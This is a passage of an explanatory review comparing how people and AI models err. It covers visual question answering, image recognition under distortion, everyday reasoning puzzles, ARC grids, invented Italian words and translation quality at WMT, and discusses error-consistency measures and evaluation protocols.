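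The display is a better explanation for V*. Pictures were at most 6.7 inches wide, and people couldn't zoom in. Enlarging the pictures from 2.5 to 6.7 inches raised overall accuracy by only 2.7 points, but Kang and colleagues suggest that many targets were still too small at the largest size. A condition with zoom would settle the matter, but they didn't run one. People may also have rushed. In guided search and free viewing, they typically looked at a picture for only two or three seconds, although they had no time limit.

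The 98.95% score on V* shows that people can solve the tasks, which Kang's team says is all the original authors wanted to establish. The 60.6% score shows how well people do when the picture is small and they can't enlarge it.

Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard human baseline. Of the four conditions, it is the closest to how models take the test, and people agree with one another most under it. They also recommend giving people and models the same items, options and scoring. Where small details matter, people should be able to zoom, or the score should be labelled as limited by the display. Reports should give the exposure time, question order, image size and resolution, viewing distance, answer format, number of people per item and how much they agreed.

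Under these rules, the new V* score needs the label. Guided search still puts people at a disadvantage, because the picture is gone when they answer, while a model can use it throughout. Kang's team calls guided search a standard reference, not an upper limit on what people can do.

### Which questions each kind of model gets wrong

Kang and colleagues had four sets of human answers to the same questions, so they could also check which set of answers had mistakes most like a model's. They had reason to expect two kinds of model to differ. A dual encoder, such as CLIP, turns the picture and each possible answer into separate lists of numbers and picks the answer closest to the picture. It processes the picture without any information about the question, rather like a person who glimpses a scene and only then learns what to report. An autoregressive model, the kind behind chatbots, generates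 its answer from the picture and the question together, which is more like guided search.

For each condition, the researchers counted the questions on which either the model or the people's majority answer was right, but not both. They divided this count by the number expected if the model's errors fell at random. This ratio is roughly one minus kappa, the measure of error consistency, so a lower ratio means more shared errors.

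The results for SigLIP, a dual encoder with an accuracy of 59.5%, show why the division is necessary. If its errors were random, it would disagree with the glimpse majority on about 430 questions and with the guided-search majority on about 410, only because people in guided search were right more often. It actually disagreed with the glimpse majority on about 370 questions, fewer than with the majority in any other condition.

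Five of the six dual encoders shared the most errors with people who had glimpsed the picture, and the sixth with people in the cued glimpse. Of the 14 autoregressive models, eight were closest to guided search and three to free viewing. The three least accurate were closest to a glimpse condition. Even the best pairings of a model with a condition reached a kappa of only about 0.4, while one person in guided search agreed with the majority of the others at 0.63.

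These matches could have a dull explanation. Some questions are hard for everybody, perhaps because the picture is cluttered or the wording is odd, and kappa doesn't remove this shared difficulty. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, make the point precisely by rewriting the formula:

kappa = 2 × Cov(m, p) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here m is 1 if the model gets an item right and 0 if it doesn't, p is the share of people who get it right, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when m and p tend to be high on the same items. Kappa is therefore above zero whenever a model tends to fail on the same items as people, whatever the reason.

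To control for this, Kang and colleagues sorted the questions into five groups by how many people got them right. Within each group, they shuffled the model's right and wrong answers among the questions a thousand times. The shuffled model has the same accuracy as the real one and still does worse on questions people find hard, but any finer resemblance to people's answers is lost. After shuffling, every model looked closer to the glimpse than to guided search. The dual encoders' resemblance to people given a glimpse is therefore mostly what one would expect from the models' low accuracy, and only one of the six, CoCa, was more glimpse-like than its shuffled versions. But nine of the 14 autoregressive models, including all the strongest, were more like guided search than their shuffled versions were.

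As another control, the researchers matched accuracy directly by forming 16 pairs from four of the dual encoders and four strong autoregressive models. In each pair, they dropped questions that only the autoregressive model got right until the two scores were within a point of each other. After this matching, guided search was not the closest viewing condition for any dual encoder, and it was the closest for the autoregressive model in only six pairs, four of which involved Qwen2.5-7B. Part of the autoregressive models' resemblance to careful viewers had therefore come from their higher accuracy.

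The team also tested whether the models were answering from the wording of the questions alone. Without the picture, accuracy fell to between 49% and 60%, and the errors did not match any one viewing condition. The difference between the two kinds of model remained on the questions that a model missed without the picture.

The overall difference between the two kinds of model is better supported than the result for any one model. Each majority is based on about six people, and between four and eleven autoregressive models are closest to guided search, depending on how one treats ties and measures agreement. In a statistical model that adjusts for accuracy, the difference between the two kinds is only just significant (p = 0.048), and the adjustment is unreliable because every autoregressive model was more accurate than every dual encoder.

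Kang and colleagues decline to conclude that any model processes pictures as people do. The two kinds of model differ in when they receive the question, but also in training data, size and image resolution. The human conditions also differ in more than timing, because people who get the question afterwards have to remember the picture. When the researchers cut the detail available to Qwen2.5-7B, its accuracy fell from 88% to 76% and its errors became more like those people make in free viewing, not those they make after a glimpse. This fits the idea that guided search depends on finding details, but the drop in accuracy alone could have caused the shift.

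In a follow-up, the researchers told 12 models to predict what a person would answer in a given condition, for instance after seeing the picture for 80 milliseconds. The instruction changed between 9% and 60% of a model's answers but did not bring those answers closer to the ones people gave in that condition. The models' accuracy varied by at most 3 points between the imagined conditions, compared with 14 points for people. Developers who want a human baseline for brief viewing therefore still have to test people.

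### Do more accurate models fail more like people?

This item-by-item method comes from object recognition. Geirhos and colleagues, who reported the low kappa between people and image networks in 2020, also found that the 16 standard networks they tested shared more errors with one another than people shared with one another. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between two networks of different designs, with 18 and 121 layers. On pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, CORnet-S, which its developers had modelled on the brain's visual system, had a kappa of 0.066 with people, while AlexNet, from 2012, had 0.080. Networks with better scores on ordinary photographs made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or on the pictures with mixed shape and texture.

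A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) published a larger study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures and tested 52 models on the same sets. On five sets, including sketches and silhouettes, people were more accurate than the models, and more accurate models made errors more like people's. On the other 12, which included noisy and low-contrast pictures, the best models were more accurate than people, and more accurate models were no more human-like.

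This pattern is partly arithmetic, because kappa can't be high when two accuracies are far apart. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) calculated that the highest error consistency any model could reach with the people tested on these same pictures is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. The limit falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. Within a family of related models, error consistency tended to peak where accuracy was about the same as people's.

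The protocol accounts for another part of the gap. People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, too briefly to pick up much fine detail, while the models received the sharp picture. Wolff and colleagues blurred the pictures before giving them to an existing model, without retraining it. The model's error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, the same as people's.

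They found the best amount of blur by trying several, which could have inflated the result, but a filter based on 1979 measurements of human contrast sensitivity did almost as well, at 0.365. Shrinking the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels also helped, giving the ordinary model 0.35. The previous record was 0.31, held by Imagen, an image generator that can also classify pictures. Researchers had suggested that learning to generate images made Imagen's errors more human, but the shrinking result weakens that claim because Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels.

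Wolff and colleagues suspect that the formula isn't the only reason for the trade-off, since a machine that outperforms people must use features of the picture that people don't. That seems too strong, because some human errors are lapses of attention or slips of the hand, and a model could avoid those while relying on the same features.

How hard the pictures are also matters, as Xu and colleagues show. A given amount of blur and a given amount of noise have no common unit, so they graded each distortion by its effect on people:

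difficulty score = (mean accuracy on distorted pictures − mean accuracy on clear pictures) / spread of accuracy on clear pictures

The researchers first put the accuracies on a logarithmic scale. A more negative score means the pictures are harder for people. They compared convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring patches, with vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of it directly. The transformers were usually more accurate on clear pictures, but with mild distortion the convolutional networks' errors were more like people's. With severe distortion the transformers' errors were more like people's, a reversal that an average over all distortions would hide.

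Xu and colleagues also checked whether respondents who failed on the same picture gave the same wrong answer, which kappa ignores. On low-contrast pictures, people largely agreed about which ones were hard but often named different wrong objects, so a high kappa on such pictures doesn't mean a model and a person are making the same mistake.

Newer models have not generally closed the gap. On *LAION-C* (2025), a more recent set of distorted pictures, error consistency between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. Athreya and Malladi report the most favourable result for newer models. They tested 45 models on tasks from research on Gestalt perception, the way people group parts into wholes. One task was to name the objects in 80 black silhouettes from the 2020 study. In that study, networks averaged 54% on silhouettes and people averaged 75%. In the new test, 34 of the 45 models were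 more accurate than people.

Only four of those 34 models had an error consistency with people of at least 0.489, the average between two people. All four were commercial, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The other 30 typically reached about 78% of the average between two people. Across all 45 models, accuracy and error consistency were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.38.

Accuracy limits how high kappa can go, although Athreya and Malladi say that it leaves kappa free to vary. The people in their study were right about 72% of the time, so a model with 90% accuracy can't have a kappa above about 0.44 with them, even if all its errors fall on the pictures that people find hardest. Any model with an accuracy above roughly 89% was therefore certain to fall below the human level of kappa, however closely its errors matched people's. The protocols also varied between models.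 For 15 of them, the researchers used other silhouettes to work out how the model represented each category, while the chatbots, like the people, had to name the objects without such preparation. The study used 80 pictures, far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues advise for measuring kappa, so the order of the top models is uncertain.

The results for the four commercial models seem to contradict those of Xu and colleagues, who found that no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other, but Xu's team tested older, openly available models, mostly on other kinds of distortion. Silhouettes were already among the pictures on which more accurate models made more human-like errors in 2021. Even within the Gestalt tasks, a model's rank on one task was a poor predictor of its rank on another, so a model that fails like people on silhouettes may still fail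 quite differently on noisy or low-contrast photographs.

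## Reasoning problems that people and models both get wrong

Researchers can change a single word in a reasoning problem and see whether people and models start to make the same mistake. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) did this with short everyday scenarios in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the respondent chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models both do well on this. If the soup is on the table instead, the intended answer is "colder", and both tend to get it wrong.

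### One changed word

The test had 433 problems. Each of 142 people answered 55 of them and on average got 71% right, where guessing would give 50%. Of the 46 models, the researchers could run and inspect 42 themselves and could only query the other four.

Each of the 11 categories of problem had one form that asked for the outcome of an event and another that asked for its cause, which gives 22 averages to compare. The averages of gemma-4-12b, a small open model, were the closest to people's, with a correlation of 0.89. For example, when a problem had Ali turn around, both people and the model did better if the thing north of him was Chicago than if it was a painting, although turning around changes neither location. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, had found something similar with the Wason task, in which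 respondents choose the cards that would test a rule. People and several language models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones.

A high correlation between category averages isn't very surprising, since any respondent might find problems about compass directions harder than problems about soup. Within categories, the evidence of similarity is weaker. In 15 of the 22 cases, gemma's answers predicted a participant's answers about as well as the participants' average did. But each problem got only about 18 answers, so that average is noisy, which makes it easier to match.

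To check whether people were just careless, Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group and later repeated the questions they had got wrong. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.60, and the odds of a wrong second answer were almost four times as high after a wrong first answer, so most of the errors were not random slips.

The ceiling for a model that predicts people's answers is higher than 0.60. If two noisy measurements of the same people correlate at 0.60, a perfect predictor could correlate with either of them at up to √0.60, or about 0.77. Averaging over many people removes more noise, which is how gemma could reach 0.89. So that figure doesn't mean that gemma predicts people better than they predict themselves.

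Another set of problems changed only one word, which should have made no difference. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said that the coffee would get colder. When the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1% said that the stew would. When nearly everyone fails an item, it is reasonable to question the answer key, as in the dispute over grammar tests. Readers who expect every sentence to matter may assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew, and people seldom heat coffee that way. This is a sensible reading of a very short story, but the answer still depended on the content. On these problems, gemma's correlation with people was only 0.40.

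The strongest models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, and they avoided many of the mistakes that people made.

### Choosing the better explanation

In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) tested whether people and models fail on the same items when choosing the best explanation for something. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". Respondents choose what happened in between. The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the other option is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone.

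Each of 120 people answered 40 of the 160 items, and they got 78.8% right. They scored 82.5% on the items that DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong, which is slightly worse than guessing. R1's accuracy was 89.4%, so the 47.8% comes from only 17 items. These numbers give an error consistency (kappa) of about 0.24 between R1 and an average person. Arthur doesn't report how closely two people agree, so it is hard to say whether that is high.

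The same pattern appeared across all eight models. People scored 84.6% on items that at least three quarters of the models got right, and 48.7% on items that at least three quarters of them got wrong.

Scores near 50% may also be a sign of bad items, because people will split about evenly if neither explanation is clearly better. The dataset was also built using an older language model, BERT, to select the pairs of explanations that were hardest to tell apart, which could have let in more of these items. Some of the 17 shared failures may therefore be disagreements with the answer key.

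### Response time and reasoning tokens

Researchers can also compare people and models by how much work a problem takes them. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps as pieces of text called tokens before they answer. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues compared the number of these tokens with the time people took on the same problems. They counted tokens because a model's running time depends mostly on its hardware (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*, 2025). *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that token counts and human response times had an average correlation of 0.57 within a type of problem. Across types of problem the correlation was 0.97, but that figure is based on only seven averages.

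Arthur made the same comparison for the 160 explanation problems. Longer problems take longer to read, and length alone correlated with response time at 0.67, so Arthur took the logarithm of each item's average response time and token count, removed the part of each that length could predict, and correlated what remained. The correlations for the seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55.

The ceiling on prediction is easier to calculate here. When Arthur split the participants into halves, the reliability of their response times was 0.861, so a perfect predictor could explain about 86% of the variation. The best model explained 30%, or about 35% of what was possible. Noise between a model's runs also lowers its correlation. Averaging 25 runs of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, raised its correlation from 0.41 to 0.55.

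DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when Arthur told it to think step by step. R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, reached 0.33, but the difference was not statistically significant. The match with human response times may therefore depend little on the special training that reasoning models get.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that the tokens a model writes before answering may not help it reach the answer. They varied how much GPT-OSS-120B wrote before answering, down to nothing, and accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. They suggest that the training data paired harder problems with longer solutions, and that models reproduce this pattern.

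Two results count against this. Arthur found that a higher effort setting raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the hardest third of the items from 54% to 69% but made no reliable difference on the easiest. Extra tokens can't help much on problems that a model already solves, which may be why Vankov's team saw so little effect. Hu and Wang also cite an earlier experiment by Hu's group with models that had learned to copy a reasoning model's written solutions. The copies' correlation with human response times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they copied. If imitating long solutions to hard problems were enough, the copies should have correlated about as well.

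Hu and Wang's own experiment is less conclusive. The correlation between token counts and people's response times was the same at low, medium and high effort, but the effort setting hardly changed the number of tokens on arithmetic, so there was little reason to expect a difference there. They also found that the models wrote more for harder arithmetic in 47 of 48 comparisons, and they conclude that a model learns during training how much to write for each kind of problem. Vankov and colleagues could accept that conclusion. The number of tokens is a fair guide to which problems people find hard, but it doesn't show that a model uses tokens the way people use time.

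### Wrong answers rewritten as programs

As with the low-contrast pictures, people and models can fail on the same item but give different wrong answers. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compared the wrong answers people and models gave to a set of puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The respondent works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid by filling in the cells.

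In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. The most frequent wrong answer fits a different rule, in which the rightmost shape turns red. That rule works for the first two examples but not for the third.

LeGris and colleagues looked for a rule like this behind every wrong answer. They gave a language model a short program for the correct rule and had it change a few lines. They kept the new program only if its output matched the person's or model's wrong answer, allowing small differences on larger grids. After excluding likely misclicks and other trivial errors, they found a program for 49% of people's wrong answers and 51% to 63% of the models'.

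The programs for both people and models tended to be shorter than the correct program, even after a correction for the method's tendency to shorten programs. Many in both groups fitted only some of the examples. The most common error in both was to use the right operation with the wrong feature, such as choosing the red shape by its position.

The researchers trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors by the operations each program had gained or lost. They used the 56 puzzles on which people and every model setup had made mistakes. Given one human error and one model error on the same puzzle, a classifier ranked them correctly 65% to 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the two setups that were more accurate than people, the figure was 57% to 63%, which was not reliably better than guessing.

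This doesn't show that the better models make the same kinds of errors as people. The classifiers used only counts of operations, and only for wrong answers that the method could explain. The method could replace lines but not add them, so it probably missed many errors that were more complicated than the correct rule.

People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles. The rank correlation between people's success rates and a model's was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between two model setups. An analysis of only the 56 shared puzzles would miss this difference.

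### Invented words

People also have hunches that models seem to lack. Groups of letters can carry traces of meaning, as "gl" does in "glitter" and "glow", so even an invented word can suggest a meaning. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) used data from 60 Italian speakers who saw a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, such as "enfi" and "mavinchi", seemed closer in meaning. Neither answer is correct, so the study measures how often a model makes the same choice as a person.

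Five language models matched individual people's choices between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, and only one of the ten results was reliably above chance. An older and much simpler program, fastText, which represents a word by the short runs of letters in it, matched them 66.3% of the time. People disagreed so much that even always picking the majority's choice would have matched individuals at most about 71% of the time. The test's word pairs were chosen using fastText, which gave it an advantage but doesn't explain why the language models did so badly.

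The models' answers were also unstable. Each model answered every item three times, and its three answers matched on 16% to 60% of items, depending on the model and the prompt. Coin tosses would match on 25%. In many cases a model had no consistent answer, rather than a consistent one that differed from people's.

When the options were real words and only the target was invented, several models did about as well as fastText. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models struggle because of how they split up text. GPT-4o divides "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", keeping a real Italian ending, but splits "silargloipe" into four pieces that mean nothing in Italian. Most of the models had also learned mainly from English. Only the model trained from the start with Italian as a main language beat chance with invented options, and it did so only marginally once the researchers limited the comparison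 to items that every model had answered properly.

Response times and reasoning tokens didn't match here either. Only one of the eight correlations between them was statistically significant. Each experiment had only 50 items, so it could easily have missed a weak relationship.

### Did the participants use a chatbot?

Errors shared by people and models would mean little if some of the people had asked a model for the answers. If a model agrees with unaided participants on 60% of items, and a fifth of all participants copy its answers, the measured agreement rises to 68% (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100).

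The risk that participants will use a chatbot depends heavily on where researchers recruit them. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran online surveys with 250 people in July and August 2025 and recorded what participants typed and pasted. They flagged likely chatbot use by fewer than 10% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific and by more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. These figures are estimates, because Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a chatbot.

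*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online said they had seen chatbot text among them. The most common clues were writing style and unusually fast completion. Researchers can't check writing style when participants only choose between two keys.

Studdiford and Lupyan recruited on Mechanical Turk, but through a service that screens participants, and they collected their main data in January 2025. To look for chatbot use, they checked whether the participants fell into two groups, one of them suspiciously close to the models, and found no sign of this. The check could have missed a few chatbot users among the 142 people. It is more reassuring that people most resembled a small model that was less accurate than they were, since copying from a strong chatbot would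 probably have made their answers less like that model's.

Arthur's participants came from Prolific and spent about nine minutes on the whole study, or roughly 13 seconds per problem, which left little time to consult a chatbot. They were also less accurate than every model tested. Chatbot use can't explain the differences between people and models that LeGris's and Chen's teams found, because copying would have made the two more alike.

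### From shared errors to a shared mechanism

Even if everyone answered honestly, some items may be hard for any reasoner, so the visual-question study shuffled each model's errors among equally hard items. Arthur removed the effect of length, but an item can be ambiguous whatever its length. Changing one word is a better control because almost everything else about the problem stays the same. The ARC results also show that difficulty depends on the reasoner, since people and models found rather different puzzles hard.

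Another explanation is that models absorbed human mistakes from the text they learned from, which people wrote. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a simple version of this by measuring how common each problem's three-word sequences were and how predictable its wording was to GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Controlling for both measures hardly weakened the relationship between people's answers and the models'. But larger models pick up much subtler patterns than GPT-2 does, and this control can't remove the effect of those patterns.

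Arthur's items were public, so the models may have seen them in training. Arthur acknowledges this but argues that a model that had memorised them would have got almost everything right. Memorising the answers would also mostly reduce errors. The more serious possibility is that models have learned what people expect to happen in stories, which would lead them to make the same errors as people. The experiment with invented words shows that learning from human text doesn't always have this effect, at least when most of the text is in another language.

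Studdiford and Lupyan draw a much stronger conclusion, that people and models both solve everyday problems largely by pattern matching. On this view, a respondent reacts to the whole familiar situation, stew and stove included, rather than applying an abstract rule about heat. Their best evidence comes from gemma's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They ran the model on one version of a problem, replaced the activity of a single head with its activity from another version, and measured how far the answer shifted. Some heads responded mainly to details that shouldn't matter, such as "mountain" in place of "painting", and others mainly to changes that should, such as "south" in place of "north".

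Switching off the heads that tracked irrelevant details made gemma's answers much less like people's. Switching off the other kind had less effect than switching off heads at random. However, switching off the detail-tracking heads also reduced gemma's accuracy more, so some of the lost resemblance may be due only to the model working badly.

The argument is weaker for people than for gemma. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, distinguish mechanisms that are sufficient for a task from those that are necessary for it. Pattern matching may be sufficient to produce these errors, but other processes could produce them too. Someone with a good abstract understanding of heat would give the same wrong answer if they assumed that the stew was on the stove. Repeating the question rules out random slips, but a person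 may misread a scenario the same way twice.

De Varda's team makes a more modest claim about response times. According to Hu and Wang, the team claims that people and models respond to the same demands of a problem, but not that they follow the same steps. This fits the evidence better, because a harder problem can take more work for two solvers that have nothing else in common.

Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can form abstract models and notice their mistakes when they reflect, so their claim is mainly about people's first answers. In the repeat experiment, participants also explained their answers in writing, and those explanations could show whether they had misread the scenario or had understood it and drawn the wrong conclusion.

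## Translators and translation systems given the same texts

Most of the reasoning problems had an answer key, though some of the answers were debatable. But a sentence can have many good translations, so researchers comparing translators with translation systems have to ask people how good each version is. The result depends on who those people are and how much of the text they see.

Researchers long used programs to score translation systems by comparing their output with one human translation, the "reference", and giving points for shared words and phrases. But a perfect translation loses points if its wording differs from the reference, and the reference itself never gets a grade. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, call the method nearly useless for judging human translations or systems close to human quality.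 They instead had bilingual reviewers grade the human translation in the same way as the systems' output. Reviewers saw a Chinese sentence with one English version and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning.

### Microsoft's definition of parity

Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft defined "human parity" as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of a system's translations and those of human translations of the same test set. By that definition, their system matched professional translators on Chinese-to-English news, and it did significantly better than non-professional translators. They added that parity doesn't mean a translation is free of errors, and that the result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text.

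This definition makes parity easier to reach in a small study. Suppose scores typically vary by 25 points around their average, and the human translations are truly 2 points better. With 200 scores for each side, the difference would not be statistically significant nearly nine times out of ten, so the machine would reach parity. With 5,000 scores for each side, that would happen about once in 50 studies. A stricter definition would set in advance the largest difference that counts as parity and require enough data to rule out a larger one.

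### How re-tests changed the verdict

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable*, gave the translations that Microsoft had released to five new reviewers, two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology. The reviewers ranked the human translation, Microsoft's and Google Translate's for 503 sentences from 49 news documents, which produced 6,675 pairwise judgements. The team used these to calculate a TrueSkill score for each translation, which estimates strength from wins and losses, as a chess rating does.

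| Original language of the text | Reviewers | Human | Microsoft | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | All | 1.587 | 1.231 | Yes |
| English | All | 0.772 | 1.059 | No |
| Chinese | All | 1.939 | 1.199 | Yes |
| Chinese | Non-professionals | 1.324 | 0.940 | No |
| Chinese | Professionals | 2.247 | 1.197 | Yes |

Google Translate came last in every row. By Microsoft's definition, Microsoft's system reached parity in the second and fourth rows but not in the other three, although the translations were the same in all five.

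The rows for English originals are there because half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test came from English news, which translators had put into Chinese for an earlier contest. The systems then translated these sentences back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and the sentences first written in Chinese had a vocabulary 13% more varied than that of the translated ones.

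Toral's team found the same effect in Microsoft's own ratings, which came from the original reviewers and method. On Chinese originals, the human translations scored about 5 points out of 100 higher than Microsoft's system. This difference was significant in a model of the Chinese originals alone, but narrowly missed significance in a model of all the ratings (p = 0.06). On English originals, the system scored slightly higher than the human translations, but not significantly. The system's score was more than 6 points higher on English originals than on Chinese ones, while the human score barely changed. The choice of source text therefore helped produce the parity result.

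The professionals saw a much wider gap than the non-professionals did, and they agreed with each other more. Earlier work by Castilho found that crowd workers tend to be more lenient than professionals towards machine translation, and Toral's team suspects that its non-professionals also missed finer differences. There were only two professionals, one a native speaker of English and the other of Chinese, so personal taste could account for some of the difference between the groups.

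Microsoft's reviewers had also judged isolated sentences in random order. Its system translated each sentence separately, so it could be wrong about who "she" was or translate a name in two different ways, and a reviewer who saw one sentence at a time would not notice. Toral's reviewers read the sentences in order and could see the previous and next ones, but the team didn't test reviewers without this context. Läubli and colleagues compared judgements with and without context in 2018, using Microsoft's data. According to Toral and colleagues, reviewers in that study preferred the human translation more strongly when they judged whole documents.

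The human translations were also flawed. Native speakers of both languages examined them for Toral's team and found important faults. Microsoft's researchers had warned about such problems in general. They had seen crowd workers start from an online translation system instead of translating from scratch, and many of these workers barely knew one of the languages. Careless human translations make it easier for a system to reach parity. Toral's team used the same human translations as Microsoft, so the gap between the system and a careful professional was probably larger than the table shows.

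*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of how people evaluate translations, attributes the claims that machines translate as well as people to common shortcuts. For convenience, researchers often used inexperienced reviewers, showed sentences in isolation or asked for only a single overall score.

### Human translations in the WMT rankings

WMT is an annual contest in which companies and research groups run their translation systems on the same unseen texts. The organisers also hire translators, so reviewers can rank the human translation among the systems' translations. By 2025, all the texts were originally written in the source language, reviewers saw passages in the context of the document, and many reviewers were professional translators.

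WMT uses two scoring protocols in which reviewers first mark the errors in a translation. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they record each error's type and severity, and a formula turns these into penalty points, so a score closer to zero is better. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), they label each error as minor or major and then score the passage themselves from 0 to 100.

*REBEAL* (2026) tracks how human translations ranked under the MQM protocol. In 2022 and 2023, they ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, WMT used MQM for three pairs, one of which had two human translations, and the human translations ranked second, sixth, eighth and ninth.

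The 2025 results cover more languages. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that the human translation was in the top group in six of the 15 language pairs that included one. The table lists all 15, and a range of ranks means that the scores couldn't reliably separate the human translation from those ranked next to it. The reviewers used ESA except where the table is marked MQM.

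| Language pair | Reviewers | Human | Best system | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Japanese | Professionals | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1 |
| English–Estonian | Professionals | 83.1 | 78.8 | 1 |
| English–Icelandic | Professionals | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1 |
| Japanese–Chinese (MQM) | Professionals | −3.5 | −4.4 | 1 |
| English–Korean (MQM) | Professionals | −1.9 | −2.5 | 1–3 |
| English–Chinese | Professionals | 82.1 | 88.4 | 11–13 |
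| English–Czech | University | 84.5 | 88.7 | 3–4 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | University | 90.1 | 92.9 | 4–6 |
| Czech–German | University | 82.8 | 90.7 | 9–12 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Paid crowd | 78.5 | 77.0 | 1 |
| English–Maasai | Paid crowd | 9.6 | 9.8 | 2 |
| English–Bhojpuri | Paid crowd | 92.6 | 94.9 | 2–3 |
| English–Ukrainian | Paid crowd | 87.3 | 90.3 | 5–8 |
| English–Serbian | Paid crowd | 88.7 | 94.2 | 6 |
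| English–Russian | Paid crowd | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9–11 |

"Professionals" here are translators or linguists. The university group included linguists, researchers and students, and the crowd workers were bilingual people who had done well on the Toloka platform. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest system overall and matched or beat the human translation in 10 pairs.

The human translation reached the top group in five of the six pairs that professionals reviewed, and in only one of the other nine. This fits Toral's results, but the choice of reviewers may not fully explain it. Sponsors of different language pairs used different translation agencies, so the translators may have been better in some pairs than in others. Translation systems also have far less Icelandic and Estonian text to learn from than Russian. In English–Chinese, professional reviewers ranked the human translation in the middle.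 Reviewer reliability is a separate problem, since one person did all the scoring for English–Czech and Czech–German.

The Maasai result is weak evidence about people or machines, because both scored below 10 out of 100 and Kocmi and colleagues call the translations largely unusable.

The hired translators were professionals, but Kocmi and colleagues caution that the translators' work doesn't necessarily go through the same checks as a published book or a sworn translation. *REBEAL* reports that in the 2022 to 2024 data, reviewers found at least one error in 18.6% to 86.7% of the human-translated passages, depending on the language pair. A system that outranks a WMT translation has therefore done better than a commissioned agency translation, which may be well below what a good translator could produce with an editor and more time.

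Some translators had an advantage over the systems. For speech, the systems got the video and an automatic transcript with errors, while the translators working from Czech first corrected the transcript by watching the video. Their translations still ranked below those of the best systems.

WMT (2026) changed its human entry by encouraging translators to post-edit, which means correcting a machine translation instead of starting from scratch. It also planned a new "contrastive" form of human evaluation. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten language pairs had no human translation, either post-edited or from scratch. A post-edited translation is a useful standard for a translation agency, but it measures a person working with a machine, so it can't show how well the person would have done alone.

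*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task (2026)* used a language model to find errors and score the entries, and the resulting ranking suggests that the change matters. Post-edited human translations had an average rank of 1.3, while human translations from scratch averaged 13.3. Correcting a draft may produce better translations, but the language model may also give higher scores to translations that stay close to the structure of the source, as post-edited ones often do. The averages also probably come from different language pairs, since WMT used only one type of reference for each pair.

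A ranking by a language model is no substitute for one by people. In 2025, two models scored the human translations in 13 pairs and gave the Icelandic one the second-lowest average, although human reviewers had put it about 10 points ahead of the best system. (The text of the WMT25 paper gives the lead as 20 points, but its results table shows 9.9.)

### Different errors behind similar scores

The official scores for English–Serbian were unreliable. Reviewers had failed to mark non-existent words as errors and had marked correct passages as wrong. They had also penalised some systems for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, giving them scores anywhere from 10 to 90. A machine translation researcher with experience as a translator therefore reviewed 40 documents again in nine of the translations, marking both errors and passages that departed from the English wording but kept the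 meaning and sounded completely natural.

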